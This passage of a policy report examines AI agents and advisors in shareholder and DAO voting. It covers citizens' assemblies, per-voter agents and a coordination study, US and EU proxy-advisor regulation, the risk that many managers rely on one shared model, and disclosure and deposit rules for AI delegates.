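How much the cost matters depends on the fund's size. If 150 people meet for three eight-hour days and their time is worth $30 an hour, the time alone costs $108,000. That is trivial for a fund with $100 billion in assets, but it is more than a quarter of the annual fees of a $1 billion fund that charges 0.04 percent a year.

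A random sample of 150 people can also differ from the investors as a whole. If 54 percent of investors support a proposal, nearly one assembly in five would, by chance, start without a majority for it. Fulay and colleagues add that people who agree to attend may not be typical, and that powerful economic interests may try to capture the assembly.

A lobbyist who captured one fund's assembly would still have to persuade 150 new people at the next fund. Assemblies may be most useful for writing the policies that AI systems apply. Members could decide on the values, such as how much profit to give up for cleaner air, and the software could apply them to thousands of ballots. The fund would still need another way to check that the software had read those ballots correctly.

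### One agent for each voter

If every shareholder had a separate agent, no agent would hold more than one person's votes. This would reduce homogenization when investors want different things, but agents that run on the same model would still share its mistakes and weak points.

Separate agents can also create new problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI coordinator serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking.

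The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, the Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, compared with 30 percent for a team whose agents could message one another and 7 percent for a team without messages. In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

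Paliskara and colleagues found different causes in different settings. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the shared bookings, users' requests almost always reached the agent that completed the booking, but about a third to a half of those requests weren't yet in its working text when it acted.

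Some fixes worked well. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. The results show that reasonable agents for individual users don't coordinate reliably by themselves. Given that improvement, though, the results are weak evidence that separate agents are bound to fail.

Most of this doesn't carry over to an ordinary ballot. Ana's vote for a director uses up nothing that Ben needs, and his agent can't overwrite her vote. The count combines their choices without negotiation. Paliskara and colleagues could identify the best outcome for the group because they had assigned a value to each job or defined what counted as success, but shareholders often disagree about what to value and what counts as success. A single coordinator for their votes would bring back the shared advisor and the risk of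 capture.

The findings are more relevant to a DAO whose members' agents must divide a grants budget, or to agents bargaining over a proposal before the vote, but one also matters for casting a ballot. If Ana's agent prepares her vote on a merger and an hour later she tells the agent to oppose it, the agent may still submit the old choice. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46 percent without the rule. A voting platform could similarly refuse an agent's ballot until the agent has read its user's latest instruction.

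### US rules for advisory firms

Recent American rules mostly concern firms that sell voting advice, known as proxy advisors. Executive Order 14366, which President Trump issued on December 11, 2025, directs the SEC's chairman to consider making these firms register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals* (2025), the order also directs the Federal Trade Commission to investigate unfair competition and the Labor Department to revise rules on the fiduciary status of those who advise on voting.

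The order didn't change the law by itself, and many of its aims would need formal rulemaking, according to Morrison Foerster's *White House Issues Executive Order on Proxy Advisory Firm Oversight*. By December 2026, the SEC had issued its guidance on voting by investment advisers, but whether proxy advisors would have to register still appeared unsettled.

The SEC has also proposed leaving the rules for shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents. If that leads to fewer proposals, proxy advisors will have fewer votes to influence. But the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would also let companies use their discretion to vote shareholders' proxies in more cases where a proposal isn't in the company's materials. Shareholders could opt out for their own shares, but as with the retail voting programs, the board would benefit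 from those who didn't. The SEC published the plan for comment in September, and it was still a proposal in early December.

Courts have already blocked one way of regulating proxy advisors. Firms that engage in "solicitation", which means asking shareholders for their votes, must follow filing and antifraud rules. *Regulating Proxy Advisors*, by Paul Hastings, recounts that in 2019 the SEC took the view that proxy advice could count as solicitation, and ISS sued. A district judge ruled against the SEC's 2020 rules, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc. v. SEC* (2025).

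The judges said that solicitation means asking for authority to vote someone's shares or making a directed plea to vote a certain way. They said paid advice from a third party is neither of these and "is simply a recommendation," as quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *In Victory for ISS and Glass Lewis, D.C. Circuit Upholds Lower Court*.

That reasoning probably protects an AI company that sells recommendations too. A free chatbot is less certain to be protected because the court referred to advice given for a fee, though a chatbot answering a shareholder's question doesn't seem to be making a plea. An AI service that asks shareholders for permission to cast their votes is less likely to be protected, since asking for that authority is part of the court's definition. No court is known to have ruled on either case.

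The decision doesn't prevent regulation under other laws. Bloomberg Government's *Proxy Advisory Firms Face New Threat From Old Law at Trump's SEC* (2025) reported that business advocates still saw a way to impose narrower rules. Requiring proxy advisory firms to register as investment advisers, an option raised in the executive order, would avoid the question of whether their advice counts as solicitation.

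Antitrust law could also limit dependence on one advisor. When the Justice Department withdrew its 1987 letter to ISS in August 2026, it said that the concentration of the proxy advice market "raises significant competition concerns", but that lawfully voting as an advisor recommends does not. The withdrawal therefore threatens a dominant advisor more than its clients, though it didn't require ISS or its clients to change anything. Morrison Foerster describes the withdrawal as clearing the path for an investigation. The FTC had reportedly opened an investigation of ISS and Glass Lewis in November 2025.

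At least thirteen states have proposed or enacted disclosure requirements or other duties for proxy advisors, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026). Several of these measures cover recommendations that consider sustainability, and federal courts have stopped some states from enforcing their laws against ISS and Glass Lewis. Such rules may change what advisors recommend, but they don't make clients less dependent on the advisors.

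### Whether followers of one advisor form a group

US securities law requires anyone with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake, and it treats holders who act together as one. Six managers who each hold 1 percent and follow the same advisor are below the threshold, but if they counted as a group, they would hold 6 percent and have to disclose it.

The executive order told the SEC to examine whether investment advisers can use a proxy advisor to coordinate votes and form such a group. Daly also raised the question in January 2026, and it still appeared unresolved in December. The Justice Department's reassurance to clients concerned antitrust law, so it doesn't settle this question.

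Of the American proposals, this one most directly targets homogenization. Managers who feared being treated as a group would have a strong reason to stop copying an advisor. But a rule based on matching votes could do serious harm by penalizing managers who agree independently. Two managers may, for example, oppose the same director for missing meetings without ever speaking to each other. A manager could also avoid the rule by voting against the advisor's recommendations on a few unimportant proposals while still following them on mergers.

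A more workable test would be whether the managers had an agreement with each other, or had at least promised to follow the advice they received. Managers who happen to use the same AI model would usually have done neither, so the test would not apply to them. That may be fair to them, but it would not prevent the mistakes they share.

### Disclosure rules in Europe

Under the EU's revised Shareholder Rights Directive, adopted in 2017, proxy advisors must publish the main features of their methods and models and their main sources of information, and tell clients about conflicts of interest. The UK introduced similar duties in 2019 regulations. These disclosure rules mainly address capture. They do less to limit dependence on one advisor, because clients who know about a conflict can still all follow the same recommendation.

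The directive defines a proxy advisor as a legal person that analyzes listed companies professionally and commercially to inform investors' votes. A company that sells AI voting recommendations seems to fit this definition. A manager's in-house system probably doesn't, because the manager doesn't sell the advice to other investors. A general chatbot is harder to classify.

The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly cover AI advice on shareholder votes. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence elections and referendums, but that wording appears to refer to political votes, not votes at company meetings.

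### One model behind many managers

If ten managers each held 2 percent of a company, canceled their contracts with ISS, and built in-house systems on the same AI model, 20 percent of the votes could depend on how that model interprets a vague phrase in ten different policies. Yet proxy advice would have become less concentrated by the market shares that worry the Justice Department. No new advisory firm would need to register, and the managers would have made no agreement that turned them into a group.

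The SEC's existing guidance applies to each manager separately. It says that an investment adviser that votes for clients should investigate enough to ensure that its decisions don't rest on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. That covers a model's mistakes as well as an analyst's. Advisers that hire a proxy advisory firm should also review how the firm handles conflicts of interest, but a manager that licenses a general model may not think of the model's developer as a proxy advisory firm.

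In the full speech published by CLS Blue Sky Blog, Daly said that AI should support human judgment rather than replace it, and that people need to review AI agents' output. Daly also asked advisers to consider transparency, auditability and their fiduciary duties. But Daly was not speaking for the Commission, so these were suggestions rather than rules. Even if every manager followed them, each could carefully review its own system without learning that nine others used the same model.

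In December, SEC chairman Paul Atkins advised relying less on any single source, EconoTimes reported. His advice is broad enough to cover an AI model, but it also gives managers no way to find out how many others use the same source.

Regulators could address dependence on one advisor through existing filings. US mutual funds disclose their votes every year, and the SEC could ask them to name the base model and main data supplier they relied on and say whether a person reviewed each contested vote. Researchers could then check whether funds with similar policies agree more often when they use the same model. Naming the model would also help people tune their proposals to it, so a regulator might publish only totals or wait until the voting season had ended.

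### What DAO charters require of AI delegates

Most rules for DAO delegates, including MakerDAO's disclosure requirements, are written for human delegates. No major DAO's charter is known to require an AI delegate to disclose its model, instructions or operator. NEAR's House of Stake would need such rules if it revived its plan for an AI delegate.

A DAO can enforce some safeguards more reliably than a securities regulator can. A smart contract can end a delegation after a year or reject votes above a cap without anyone investigating. But it can't detect whether four addresses belong to one operator, or verify that a delegate uses the model its operator named.

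A DAO could discourage false declarations by making each operator lock up tokens as a deposit. The operator would record its instructions and documents for every vote, and the DAO could have someone rerun a sample of those votes on the declared model. If the answers repeatedly differed by more than the model's normal variation, the operator would lose the deposit. A high deposit could leave the DAO with fewer independent delegates, because small operators might not be able to afford it. Requiring deposits only from delegates with more than, say, 2 percent of the votes would spare most newcomers, but an operator could split its votes among several addresses to stay below the limit.
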